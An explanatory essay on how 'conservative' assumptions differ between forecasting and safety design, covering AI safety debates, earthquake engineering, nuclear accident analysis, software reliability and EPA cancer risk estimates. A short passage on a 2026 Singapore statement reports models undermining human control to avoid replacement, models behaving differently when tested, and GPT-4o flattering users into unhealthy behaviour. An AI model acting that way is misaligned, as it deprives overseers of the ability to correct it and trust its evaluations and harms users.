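# Which direction of error counts as conservative in AI safety decisions

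## What does it mean to call an assumption conservative?

In engineering and public policy, a conservative assumption is a value deliberately chosen to err in the direction that does less harm for a given decision. People who work on AI safety often use the phrase because their decisions depend on things nobody can yet measure: when far more powerful systems will arrive, what those systems will be able to do, and how hard it will be to make them do what people want. People on opposite sides of these questions all call their own assumptions conservative without contradicting each other, because some use the word for a modest forecast and others for a design that survives the worst case.

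*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length study of how to design a safe artificial mind, gives an early statement of the problem using the example of a toll bridge. A person forecasting the bridge's revenue is conservative if they assume that half as many people as expected will drive across. An engineer is conservative if they assume that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Both start from the same best estimate, which is meant to be accurate, but their assumptions differ by a factor of twenty because the forecaster is guarding against a shortage of toll money and the engineer is guarding against a collapse.

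### Predictions, assumptions and actions

Suppose the best estimate of traffic is 10,000 vehicles a day. A forecaster who knows that the present ferry carries 4,000, and who doubts that new suburbs will be built, might predict 5,000. This prediction is conservative because it stays close to what is familiar and claims no more than the evidence requires. It is a claim about the world that a traffic count can refute.

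The engineer doesn't believe her figure of 100,000 and would bet against it. She deliberately chose a figure that would be too high, so a count of 9,000 wouldn't discredit her. The gap between her figure and the best estimate is her margin. The bank that lends the money may assume 5,000, which is also conservative, since a loan that survives light traffic will survive heavy traffic. The forecaster and the bank arrive at the same number for different reasons. "Conservative" probably seems to have a single meaning because claiming little and staying safe usually call for the same figure in finance, though they don't in structural design.

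Neither figure is enough to decide what to do. A cautious action limits the harm if things turn out badly, and which action does that depends on the alternatives. At a two-dollar toll, the bridge would bring in $7.3 million a year under the best estimate and $3.65 million under the halved one. If an ordinary bridge costs $3 million a year to finance and a truck-proof one costs $5 million, a board that adopts both conservative figures will expect a loss and turn the bridge down, even though its best estimates favor building it. If people will then go on using a ferry that capsizes every few years, the cautious action might be to open a light bridge quickly, with a weight limit and a guard at the gate. So being conservative can mean predicting few cars, designing for very many, and opening promptly under restrictions.

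### From the bridge to the machine

Yudkowsky was interested in what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has become far more intelligent than they are. The usual term now is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment is separate from capability, which is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone wants it done. People worry about systems that are capable but poorly aligned.

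For such systems, Yudkowsky argued, the forecaster's conservative assumption and the designer's are often opposites, and he set them against each other in pairs.

| Question | Conservative in forecasting | Conservative in designing safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| How does the AI improve itself? | Slowly, with human help | Rapidly and under its own direction |
| How long until it far exceeds humans? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
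| How much power does it have? | It must cooperate with people to survive | Advanced nanotechnology of its own, so no need to bargain |
| Can people correct a mistake? | Someone can always pull the plug | No unrecoverable error is allowable in the first version |

Yudkowsky argued for designing to the right-hand column because an AI that stays friendly when it commands nanotechnology will probably stay friendly when it controls traffic lights, just as a minivan can cross a bridge built for tanks. The reverse may not hold. He added that the stakes count as well as the probabilities. If the weighting depended strictly on the number of lives affected, a 0.1 percent chance of the powerful AI should count as much as the certainty of the traffic controller, because the first affects billions of people and the second a few million. He did not accept that calculation strictly, but he thought its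 qualitative point was sound.

He also saw that the method fails when an engineer keeps adding assumptions until the problem has no solution. In his own subject, for example, if the system that begins improving itself is stupid enough, perhaps no training could give it values that last. He advised overdesigning where it takes little extra effort, and not giving up on overdesign too soon.

Yudkowsky said he pictured an extremely powerful AI arriving very fast partly because that was the conservative assumption, but also because he thought it the most likely outcome. Accepting the design argument gives a reader no reason to accept the forecast, and much of the design argument would still hold if evidence counted against the forecast.

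In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, Rob Bensinger (2023) uses the bridge example to help explain why machine-learning researchers carried on much as before, even though many saw a serious risk from AI. In a mid-2022 survey, 48 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least ten percent to advanced AI having an extremely bad long-term effect, such as human extinction. Only 17 percent of the researchers contacted had replied, and commenters pointed out that worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Part of Bensinger's explanation is that researchers concentrate on making conservative predictions and neglect conservative decision-making. Building a technology because a sober-sounding forecast predicts modest effects is a gamble that the forecast is right. He would rather not call such forecasts conservative, because the label confuses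 sounding normal with being robust to uncertainty.

Bensinger was asking for less caution than the bridge example suggests. When pressed in the comments, he wrote that real conservatism would mean hedging against one-in-a-thousand risks, as the designers of bridges and cars do. He wanted people who put a danger at around one in ten to act as if they believed their own estimate. A commenter objected that treating ten percent as ten percent is not worst-case thinking, and this seems right. It means checking whether a best estimate, not deliberately skewed in either direction, lies above the action threshold, the probability of danger above which acting has a better expected outcome than not acting. Someone can therefore accept Bensinger's conclusion while rejecting every conservative assumption in Yudkowsky's table.

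Another commenter on the same post proposed that being conservative means taking due account of the worst case, which covers both uses. The worst case is looking foolish for a pundit and mass death for a policymaker. In an example with invented numbers, the commenter imagined someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at ten percent and whose words will change nothing. Sounding the alarm scores −4.4 and keeping calm +0.8, mainly because the alarmist looks silly nine times in ten and nobody survives to give them credit the tenth time. If the alarm instead raises the chance of a serious response from 2 to 2.5 percent, and a serious response gives humanity a one in five chance of surviving a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone, then it adds 0.01 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. In the commenter's view, that outweighs anybody's reputation. The commenter conceded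 that this was a cynical picture of forecasters, who may keep their predictions modest because dramatic ones have often been wrong. The policymaker's version also has a limit, because a government that spends everything on one strange risk has nothing left for the next one or for ordinary life.

Readers also raised objections to the bridge analogy itself. One noted that bridge engineers have long records of traffic and can design for a physical maximum, with heavy trucks bumper to bumper in every lane. Nobody can describe the equivalent load for a machine whose architecture does not yet exist. Another reader reported a common complaint that planning for an AI with nanotechnology is like worrying that a bridge will speed up its traffic a million times. These objections don't dispute which way a designer should err, but they weaken any claim to know how far. Without a maximum to design for,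 it is hard to avoid setting the kind of impossible problem that Yudkowsky himself warned about.

### Conservative about evidence

Violet Hour, a pseudonymous commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave Bensinger a different reply, denying that the researchers were making a strategic mistake. Violet Hour argued that many of them have a conservative epistemology, meaning that they doubt abstract theoretical argument can establish strong conclusions without more directly relevant data. They think certain kinds of argument provide little or no evidence, but they are not afraid of extreme predictions as such. On this account, the survey figures mean very little, because a researcher who writes "10 percent" on a form may hold no stable belief that the number represents. Such a person does not consider literal extinction when deciding what to work on.

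Violet Hour contrasted this with the early months of COVID-19, when many people, including epidemiologists, said that evidence for masks was lacking and did not suggest wearing them anyway, even though they thought masks might help. Bensinger's distinction applies here, because a modest prediction led to a poor decision. Yet Violet Hour called the decision overly conservative, meaning that people refused to act before the evidence was in, whereas a conservative decision-maker in Bensinger's sense would presumably have handed out masks.

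The reply is persuasive as psychology, and it implies that repeating the expected-cost argument will not move someone who rejects the inputs. It is weaker as a defence, because a researcher who declines to estimate the probability of extinction and leaves it off the list of outcomes works exactly as if they had put that probability at zero. In the reply's favour, alarming arguments are easy to produce, and a person who acted on every one would act on a great many false ones. Deciding how much evidence to require therefore means choosing between errors.

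The evidence has also changed since 2023. In July 2026, after a meeting in Singapore, more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society issued a joint statement of research priorities for AI safety. They pointed to experiments in which models used limited abilities to undermine human control, for instance to avoid replacement, and to models that recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. They judged that current abilities still fell short of what a real loss of control would require. A conservative epistemologist can no longer object that there are no data, though it still takes an argument to get from these experiments to extinction.

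### The word in current use

The Singapore contributors also used the word "conservative", but in a sense that would mislead an engineer. They wrote that most evaluations of AI risk are "conservatively biased toward underestimating worst case risks". To a bridge designer, a conservative bias means that the true danger is probably smaller than the stated one, not larger as it does here. The worst behaviour that testers find in a model is only a lower bound on the worst it could do, so a report confined to their findings is conservative in that it claims no more than the evidence compels. The contributors did not recommend this approach. They cited OpenAI's failure in April 2025 to catch excessive flattery in GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users. They then described ways to make evaluations less conservative in this sense by uncovering more of the danger, such as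 testing versions of a model without its trained refusals or giving it extra tools.

A month later, "conservative" meant the higher estimate of risk, whereas in Singapore it had meant the lower one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to a report on the brokerage site Webull, the company thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose "the more conservative rating" because it was uncertain. The phrase may be the reporter's.

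The same confusion arises over timelines, which in this field are a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, will arrive. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a doubling of the rate of scientific and technological progress as one marker of its arrival. Ord's median date is 2038, but his 80 percent interval runs from 3 years to 100. He uses "more conservative voices" in the forecaster's sense, for people who stress the later years because arrival then is likelier, without weighting the dates by how much is at stake in each. He also urges governments to hedge against early arrival, when they would be least prepared, which is conservative in the engineer's sense. Both positions are consistent with the same distribution.

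The choice of sense immediately affects deployment gating, the practice of making a model's release, or the safeguards around it, depend on tests of what the model can do. Anthropic's policy, for example, lists capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattack, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company that counts "we could not rule it out" as a pass is relying on a conservative prediction about the model, whereas a company that counts it as a fail is making a conservative assumption.

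Either rule can do harm, but to different people. If a developer holds back a model that turns out to be harmless, the false alarm hurts the developer and everyone who would have used the model well. Releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous is a missed danger, and the people it hurts may never have heard of the company. Short timelines, high capability and hard alignment all sound like cautious assumptions, but whether each is conservative depends on the decision being made and on who would be harmed by an error.

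## How do engineers decide which way to err?

For each uncertain quantity, engineers assume a value that makes the failure they are checking for more likely, then see whether the design still holds. Yudkowsky's bridge designer guessed high about traffic because heavy traffic can break a bridge, and she would guess low about the strength of her steel because weak steel can too. She couldn't work from a fixed list of quantities to raise and quantities to lower, because the same quantity can prevent one failure and cause another.

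### Safety factors

Suppose an engineer is choosing a cable for a hoist. Her best estimate of the load is 10 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a tonne, and the cables she can buy break at 24 on average. Crates vary and operators jerk the controls, so she assumes a load of 12. Some cables are weaker than average, so she assumes a strength of 20. She then requires the assumed strength to be at least 1.5 times the assumed load, to cover anything she has not accounted for, such as rust or a bad splice. The ratio is 1.67, so the cable passes. By her best estimates, it is 2.4 times as strong as the job needs. She would reject a cable with an assumed strength of 17, whose ratio is only 1.42, even though it would almost certainly hold.

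Building codes fix these adjustments in advance. *Seismic Design of Reinforced Concrete Special Moment Frames* (Moehle and Hooper, 2016), a guide for practising engineers, explains the American rules for one type of earthquake-resistant frame, made of stiffly joined beams and columns. The designer multiplies the loads by load factors and the calculated strength by a reduction factor below one, then checks that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load. The reduction factor is usually 0.9 for a beam in bending. It is 0.75 for shear, in which one part of a member slides past the next and failure is more sudden.

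The end of a beam might have to resist bending of 150 kilonewton-metres from the building's own weight, 60 from people and furniture, and 120 from an earthquake. If we leave aside snow and vertical shaking, the code requires engineers to multiply the first figure by 1.2 and the other two by 1, which gives 180 + 60 + 120 = 360. They can count on only 0.9 of the beam's nominal strength, which is the strength calculated from the drawings and the specified grade of steel, so the nominal strength must be at least 400.

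The code also requires the designer to repeat the check with the building's weight multiplied by 0.9. Weight usually adds to the load, but it helps hold a frame down when an earthquake could tip it over. So for the same estimate of 150 units, the designer uses 180 in one calculation and 135 in the other.

### One beam with two strengths

The earthquake load in that example is not an overestimate. The code lets designers of these frames use one-eighth of the sideways force that would arise if the building sprang back undamaged. A strong earthquake will therefore probably bend parts of the frame permanently, and much of the designer's work is choosing which parts.

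An engineer designing a concrete building for earthquakes chooses to have the beams give way before the columns, because a column carries every floor above it and a beam carries only its own. A well-detailed beam can also bend back and forth many times without losing much strength, whereas a column that fails in shear breaks suddenly. Moehle and Hooper call column shear failure the most frequently cited cause of concrete buildings failing and collapsing in earthquakes. In this approach, called capacity design, the beams are meant to work like fuses, limiting the force that reaches the columns.

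A fuse that is stronger than its rating is dangerous, so the designer needs a high estimate of the beam's strength when she sizes the column. Under the code, she drops the 0.9 reduction and assumes that the steel yields, or starts to stretch permanently, at 1.25 times its specified strength. Allowing for this extra strength, called overstrength, raises the figure for the beam above from 400 to about 500. She therefore uses 360 to check whether the beam can carry its load, and about 500 to calculate the load it could put on the column.

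Suppose two such beams meet a column from opposite sides, in a building with floors 4 metres apart. If both beams yield at 500, they put a shear force of about (500 + 500) ÷ 4 = 250 kilonewtons on the column, ignoring a smaller term for the column's width. With the 0.75 reduction factor, the column needs a nominal shear strength of 333 kilonewtons. A designer who used the low figure of 360 for the beams would calculate a force of 180 and provide a nominal strength of 240, so the beams could break the column before they yielded. The low estimate that was cautious in the first check would therefore leave the column too weak.

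Extra strength in the wrong place does the same damage. If a contractor adds enough steel to make the beams 20 percent stronger, the column designed for 250 kilonewtons may have to resist 300. Moehle and Hooper therefore tell designers to keep excess beam strength to a minimum. Similarly, some design offices ignore the steel in the floor slab when checking that a beam can carry its load, but the code requires them to count it when they compare the beam's strength with the column's.

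The factor of 1.25 is a compromise. American reinforcing bars yield on average at about 15 percent above their specified strength and grow stronger as they stretch, so stresses well above 1.25 times the specified value are likely in a severe earthquake. Moehle and Hooper expect unplanned strength elsewhere in the building to make up the difference. The code also requires the columns at a joint to be only 1.2 times as strong in bending as the beams. In the example, the columns could have a combined strength of only 960, while the beams might reach 1,000. Studies cited in the guide found that the ideal pattern of damage, in which only the beams and the feet of the columns yield, requires a ratio of about four or more, which is impractical in most buildings. Designers therefore accept that some columns will yield, and add closely spaced steel hoops to keep those columns from breaking. Vijayanarayanan,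 Goswami and Murty (2017) found that codes differ considerably in the ratio they require.

### When the direction is hard to see

In a frame, a designer can usually work out which way to err by tracing the forces through it. This is harder in a nuclear reactor that has lost its cooling water. When a large pipe breaks, the chain reaction stops, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat as it decays. Emergency pumps must refill the reactor before the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, gets too hot. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires the calculated cladding temperature to stay at or below 2,200°F, about 1,200°C.

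In the early 1970s nobody could simulate such an accident well, so the regulators prescribed pessimistic inputs in a part of the regulations called Appendix K. By the NRC's count, it describes about 40 required and acceptable features of a calculation. Most of them still apply, according to the August 2026 text of *Appendix K to Part 50* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. The analyst assumes that the reactor was running at 1.02 times its licensed power, unless the company can show that its instruments justify a smaller allowance. She takes the heat from decaying fission products to be 1.2 times the values in a 1971 draft standard. She also assumes that the emergency cooling system suffers whichever single failure would do the most damage.

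For some inputs, the regulators did not specify which direction was pessimistic. For example, the main coolant pumps might be jammed or spinning freely while the core refills. The analyst must assume whichever gives the hotter cladding, which in practice means calculating both cases.

The conservative assumption about pressure in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, depends on what the analyst is checking. To check whether the core will be cooled after a pipe breaks, the analyst must assume that all the equipment for reducing that pressure is working. This is conservative, although it looks optimistic, because low pressure outside the broken pipe makes it harder for steam to escape from the core, and the trapped steam holds back the water coming in. An analyst checking whether the building might burst would use the highest plausible pressure, and so would assume that some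 of the same equipment had failed.

Even carefully chosen pessimistic inputs can give the wrong answer. *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, guidance issued by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2019, warns that one set of inputs may not be conservative for every safety limit. Pessimistic assumptions can cancel each other out, and an assumption that is conservative at the start of an accident may not be conservative later. Such assumptions can also lead an analysis to predict a misleading sequence of events, or the right events at the wrong times.

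The IAEA's earlier edition, from 2009, gives two examples of pessimistic assumptions that can make a result too optimistic. Assuming a high core power adds heat, but in a small leak the calculation may then show a boiling mixture of steam and water standing high in the core, where it cools the fuel, and the predicted peak temperature may be too low. Assuming that steam drags water along only weakly makes the upper core hotter, but it also makes more water appear to stay in the system, so the core seems to refill sooner than it really would.

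The IAEA advises analysts to vary their inputs to see how the results change, and to check the most important scenarios against a best estimate. It no longer suggests making every assumption pessimistic at once, except where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited. Advanced AI fits that exception fairly well, but limited knowledge also makes it harder to notice when a pessimistic assumption has backfired.

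### Replacing pessimism with a stated uncertainty

By the late 1980s, experiments had shown that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than those calculated under Appendix K. The NRC announced in the *Federal Register* (1988), the government's journal of new rules, that companies could use a realistic model instead if they estimated the uncertainty in its results and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC considered a 95 percent probability adequate. Engineers call this approach best estimate plus uncertainty.

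In an invented example, a company might calculate 2,150°F under Appendix K and pass without knowing how much of that figure was margin. A realistic model might give a best estimate of 1,700°F and a 95th percentile of 1,950°F, which the true value is very unlikely to exceed. Using the 95th percentile, the company still errs on the high side, but everyone can see that the margin is 250 degrees and argue about whether that is enough.

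Money was one reason for the change. Appendix K was limiting the power at which some reactors could run, and the NRC valued a 5 percent increase at between $18 million and $127 million per plant. The NRC also gave safety reasons. Inaccurate calculations could lead to poorer cooling systems and operating procedures. And tight limits on how power was distributed within the core, a precaution against one kind of accident, made it harder to guard against another. They made it harder to protect the reactor vessel from neutrons, which make its steel brittle, and a brittle vessel can crack if cold water suddenly enters while the vessel is under pressure.

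A member of the public objected that the change was only about saving money and that large conservatisms did no harm. The NRC replied that safety factors exist because of uncertainty and should shrink as the uncertainty does, since keeping an unnecessary margin uses up resources that could improve safety elsewhere. It believed the safety benefits were substantial but admitted they were hard to quantify. It also said the net effect would vary from plant to plant, and that some plants might end up with less emergency cooling capability. The objector was wrong that a large margin can do no harm, but had reason to be suspicious, since the NRC could quantify the savings but not the safety gains. The NRC's best defence was probably that large pipe breaks are so rare that the choice of method hardly affected the risk to the public.

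A formula in Appendix K also turned out to err in the dangerous direction, because under some conditions it overstated how well the fuel would be cooled. The NRC let companies that already used the formula keep it, because the rest of their calculation was so pessimistic, until changes to the model lowered its calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more. This was defensible, but part of the margin now offset a known error.

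Some companies asked the NRC to let them report only the errors that had made their results too optimistic. The NRC refused, reasoning that a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model. It also decided to add up the sizes of errors without letting them cancel. A company that finds one error of +40°F and another of −40°F must report a total of 80°F, which exceeds the 50°F threshold for notifying the NRC within 30 days.

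Companies were slow to give up the old method. In 2000 the NRC noted that most evaluations still relied on Appendix K, and the current eCFR text keeps it as an alternative. Prescribed pessimistic assumptions are simple to apply, and a plant with plenty of room below the limit gains little from a more accurate calculation. They are also easy to overdo, partly because cautious inputs can compound. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), from the British nuclear industry's Safety Case Forum, describes over-conservatism as relatively common and lists excessive production costs among its symptoms.

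### Choosing the most pessimistic belief

All these methods assume that engineers know roughly what range of values a quantity could take. For software that rarely fails, they may not even know that. Suppose an assessor must decide whether the software that shuts down a reactor will fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The standard Bayesian approach begins with a prior, a probability distribution describing her beliefs about the failure rate before testing. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), her confidence that the failure rate is acceptable after a run of tests without failure is the prior probability that the rate is acceptable and all the tests succeed, divided by the prior probability that all the tests succeed.

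An assessor can seldom justify a whole prior distribution for how often software fails. She might be able to defend being 90 percent sure, based on how the software was built, that it fails no more than once in 10,000 times, but she has no evidence for how to spread her belief within that range or beyond it. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed a method for this called conservative Bayesian inference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the assessor considers every prior that fits the beliefs she can defend and adopts the result that gives her claim the least support.

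In this example the worst prior is easy to find. All of the 90 percent goes at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest failure rate it allows, so that clean tests favour it as little as possible. The other 10 percent goes just above 1 in 1,000. That is bad enough to make the claim false but otherwise as good as it can be, so clean tests do as little as possible to rule it out. If the tests are independent of each other, her confidence after *n* clean tests is at least

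θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where θ is the 0.9 she can defend, ε is 1 in 10,000 and b is 1 in 1,000. She starts at 90 percent, reaches 95.7 percent after 1,000 clean tests and 99.3 percent after 3,000.

The dangerous possibility is software that is only slightly too unreliable, because testing is least likely to expose it. An assessor who tried to be pessimistic by assuming that bad software fails one time in ten would end up far too confident. Software that bad has almost no chance of passing 1,000 tests, so a clean run would rule it out and leave her practically certain that the claim was true.

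The worst prior also changes with the question. Suppose the assessor has seen 3,000 clean tests and now wants the highest defensible probability that the software will fail the next time it is needed. The same search then moves the doubtful 10 percent to a failure rate of about 1 in 2,200. A higher rate, if true, would make failure more likely, but the clean tests would also be stronger evidence against it. The pessimistic assumption about the failure rate has fallen by more than half, although the software, the tests and the defensible beliefs have not changed.

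The method is conservative only about the parts of the prior that the assessor leaves unspecified. If she can defend only 50 percent confidence in the 1-in-10,000 rate, then 1,000 clean tests raise her confidence to 71 percent instead of 95.7. A careless starting belief can therefore cause more error than the worst-case search can correct. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the method becomes less pessimistic as she specifies more of her prior, with its answers approaching those of ordinary Bayesian inference. The margin shrinks as uncertainty falls, which the NRC had argued should happen for reactors.

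To decide which way to err, an engineer has to name the failure first and then ask how the quantity she is estimating contributes to it. If the answer isn't obvious, she has to try both a high and a low estimate. The safe direction depends on the quantity's role in that particular failure. For example, a developer should guess high about an AI model's skill at finding software flaws when worried about what a thief could do with the model, but guess low when relying on the same model to catch intruders.

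## What goes wrong when caution is built into the risk estimate?

Pessimistic inputs help a reactor engineer decide whether a particular design passes. But a public health regulator has to decide which of hundreds of hazards to tackle first, and if she exaggerates each of them to be safe, she can protect people less well. American economists and scientists argued about this problem in the 1980s and 1990s in relation to chemicals that cause cancer. People who build numerical models of AI risk now face many of the same choices.

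### How the EPA estimated cancer risks

In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidelines under which its scientists looked for a "plausible upper bound" on a chemical's cancer risk, a figure that the true risk is very unlikely to exceed. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how the scientists reached this figure in three steps, favoring a higher estimate in each.

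They began with emissions, often assuming that factories ran at full capacity, though few did. For new dyes they assumed 40 years of use, although the average dye's economic life was less than a third of that.

Next they estimated people's exposure. They predicted how benzene would spread from one type of chemical plant using weather data from Pittsburgh, where conditions often keep pollution concentrated near the ground. The industry later redid the calculation with local weather for each plant and concluded that the EPA's figures were more than 50 percent too high on average. The scientists calculated the "maximum individual risk" for an imaginary person who spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

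The third step, estimating how likely a given dose is to cause cancer, left the most room for choice. Regulators worry about lifetime risks of around 1 in 10,000 or less, which no affordable experiment can detect, so scientists studied heavily exposed workers or animals given very large doses, and extrapolated to lower doses. The EPA typically assumed that risk is proportional to dose. In most other models risk falls faster than dose, and their estimates were often hundreds of times lower. The EPA then chose the steepest line that the data allowed at the 95 percent confidence level, which usually raised the estimate two- or threefold. It converted animal doses to human ones by surface area instead of weight, which multiplied the estimated risk by about 13 if the animals were mice. It also counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones, and used data from the most sensitive strain and sex.

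### Compounding and misranking

Each of these choices looks reasonable alone, but the final estimate is a product of several factors, so the exaggerations multiply. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagined a risk that depends on five independent factors. If an assessor doubles the expected value of each factor (the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities), the estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk.

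Real cases could be much worse. Decision analysts estimated the risk from perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, using just two options for each of three choices: a straight or curved dose-response line, scaling by weight or surface area, and data from rats or mice. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody could say which combination was right, but standard EPA procedure would have led to the highest estimate, and the officials deciding what to do would usually have seen only that number.

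If the EPA had overstated every risk by the same factor, those officials could still have put the risks in the right order. But the exaggeration varied. Suppose substance A causes 20 cancers a year and substance B causes 10, and assessors overstate A twofold and B tenfold. The official figures are then 40 and 100, so the regulator restricts B first. If A is the obvious substitute for B, restricting B causes more cancer. The EPA's rules made such reversals likely. For example, the EPA used the most sensitive species, so a chemical tended to look worse the more species it had been tested on.

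The problem was greater when comparing cancer with other harms. In 1985 the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol, expecting 150,000 fewer children to have potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood, and possibly 5,000 fewer deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease among middle-aged men. Critics objected that petrol with less lead would probably contain more benzene, a carcinogen. Scientists had estimated the risk from benzene by extrapolating from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million to concentrations more than a thousand times lower, then applying the result to the whole population. For lead, they counted only harms documented at or near everyday exposures. They estimated deaths only among white men aged 40 to 59, for whom they had the best data, and assumed no deaths among anyone else.

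The EPA reached the right decision anyway. Even the inflated estimate attributed fewer than four cancers a year to benzene from service stations, and further analysis suggested that cutting lead would reduce benzene too, since leaded petrol was ruining the catalytic converters that clean car exhaust. If the estimated harms from lead and benzene had been closer, the unequal caution might have kept lead in petrol.

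### Avoiding the worst case can double the harm

Nichols and Zeckhauser also showed that worst-case thinking can lead to the wrong choice even with only two options. A year's exposure to chemical A carries a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5 percent chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. The chance of getting cancer from B is therefore 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A. Someone who compares worst cases will still choose A, because B's risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

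At those rates, a million people exposed to A would get about 100 cancers a year. The same people exposed to B would get either none or 1,000, and 50 on average. Choosing A to avoid B's worst case therefore doubles the expected number of cancers. Even a risk-averse individual has no reason to choose A, because she either gets cancer or doesn't, and B makes cancer less likely.

A government might still prefer a certain 100 cancers to a small chance of 1,000. Nichols and Zeckhauser were sceptical of this preference, but their main reply was that it concerns how bad the outcomes are, so it gives no reason to misstate how likely they are. A homeowner may pay $200 for fire insurance when her expected loss is $100, and she can do that without exaggerating the chance of a fire.

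They proposed that scientists report each plausible estimate with the probability that it is right, and that officials act on the expected value. If there is a 90 percent chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in 100,000. This is about a fifth of the upper bound and nearly twice the most likely figure. If people dread cancer more than heart attacks, officials can give a cancer death more weight when they decide how much to spend on preventing it.

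This relies on separating risk assessment, which estimates a danger, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. The separation is meant to stop officials from distorting the science to suit a policy, and scientists from making policy decisions through their technical assumptions. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that it would be hard to achieve. For steps such as extrapolating from animals to people, nobody could judge the probabilities objectively, and for the time being they saw no alternative to asking experts for subjective estimates.

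### Were the estimates really too high?

Adam Finkel (1989), in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, doubted that risk assessments generally exaggerate risk. For 23 substances, researchers could compare predictions from animal tests with cancer rates in people. The predictions were about right on average, with some large errors in both directions. Finkel expected critics to object that the comparison left out every chemical that harms rodents but has never been shown to harm people. The objection is fair, because the worst exaggerations would be among those chemicals.

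He also thought the caution made up for dangers the assessors had left out. They treated everyone as equally susceptible, though his preliminary work suggested that one person in twenty might be about 25 times as susceptible as the average. They often ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower. Even assuming a straight dose-response line could understate the risk. For vinyl chloride, used to make plastic, extrapolating from high doses gave a potency nine times lower than extrapolating from low ones.

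Finkel also found that some critics had miscalculated compounding. Suppose an assessor multiplies three values, each with a 5 percent chance of being too low. For the kind of distribution that risk analysts commonly use, the product has about a 1 in 500 chance of being too low. The critics' method gives 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, which is the chance that all three values are too low. The product can be too low more often than that because one bad underestimate can outweigh two mild overestimates.

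Finkel's most important point was that a high percentile does not necessarily exaggerate a risk by much. He noted that radon averaged about 10 picocuries per litre of air in a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, but only about a fifth of the homes exceeded that level, because a few very high readings had pulled the average up. Uncertain risks often follow the same pattern. If a scientist's standard error is a factor of 25 in either direction, the expected value is about as high as the 95th percentile.

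This doesn't refute the 32-fold example, which starts from expected values, but it does mean that nobody can tell how much a chain of upper bounds exaggerates the risk without knowing how wide the uncertainties are. The exaggeration can still be large. In one of Finkel's illustrations, three inputs are each almost certainly right to within a factor of 100, and multiplying their 95th percentiles gives about 30 times the expected value.

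He denied that any single number is free of value judgments. In another of his examples, the most likely value of a risk is 0.75, the median is 10, the expected value is 36.5 and the 95th percentile is 141. Choosing the median treats errors in either direction as equally bad, whatever their size, while choosing the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate. Anyone who asks for a best estimate therefore has to say which kind they mean. Nichols and Zeckhauser had asked for the expected value, so the objection applies more to critics who wanted the most likely value.

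### The dispute at the National Research Council

Finkel later sat on the National Research Council committee that reviewed the EPA's methods in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994). The members could not agree on how the EPA should choose its defaults, the assumptions it uses when it lacks specific evidence, so they published two opposing appendices.

In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Finkel proposed that the EPA list the models that knowledgeable scientists find plausible and adopt the one that gives the highest risk. The agency would then describe the uncertainty in that model's numbers and let officials choose how cautious to be. His proposal resembles the precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof is no reason to delay protection, but applies to the choice of model.

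Finkel compared the regulator to a traveller who doesn't know whether the airport will have a 20-minute queue or none. She would rather arrive ten minutes early than ten minutes late, so she plans for the queue. Finkel argued that the public feels the same way about health, and that Congress had said so by requiring "an ample margin of safety" for air pollutants. He didn't think officials could add that margin to a neutral estimate afterwards. Unless somebody explores the pessimistic models, nobody knows what the margin has to guard against, and a standard safety factor will be too large for some chemicals and too small for others.

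Roger McClellan, then president of the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, and D. Warner North replied in *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious defaults but objected to Finkel's rule for replacing them. Under that rule, a default would give way only if scientists no longer found it plausible or if a plausible alternative gave a higher risk. They thought this would discourage research. For formaldehyde, the EPA's default gave an upper bound of 0.016 on the cancer risk at one part per million. Measurements of how much of the chemical reached the tissues of rats lowered the bound to 0.0028, and later measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.00033, about a fiftieth of the original.

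They also thought Finkel's traveller would want more than one number. She would want to know that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20 percent chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes and a less than 5 percent chance of taking over an hour. She could then decide how much she minds missing the plane.

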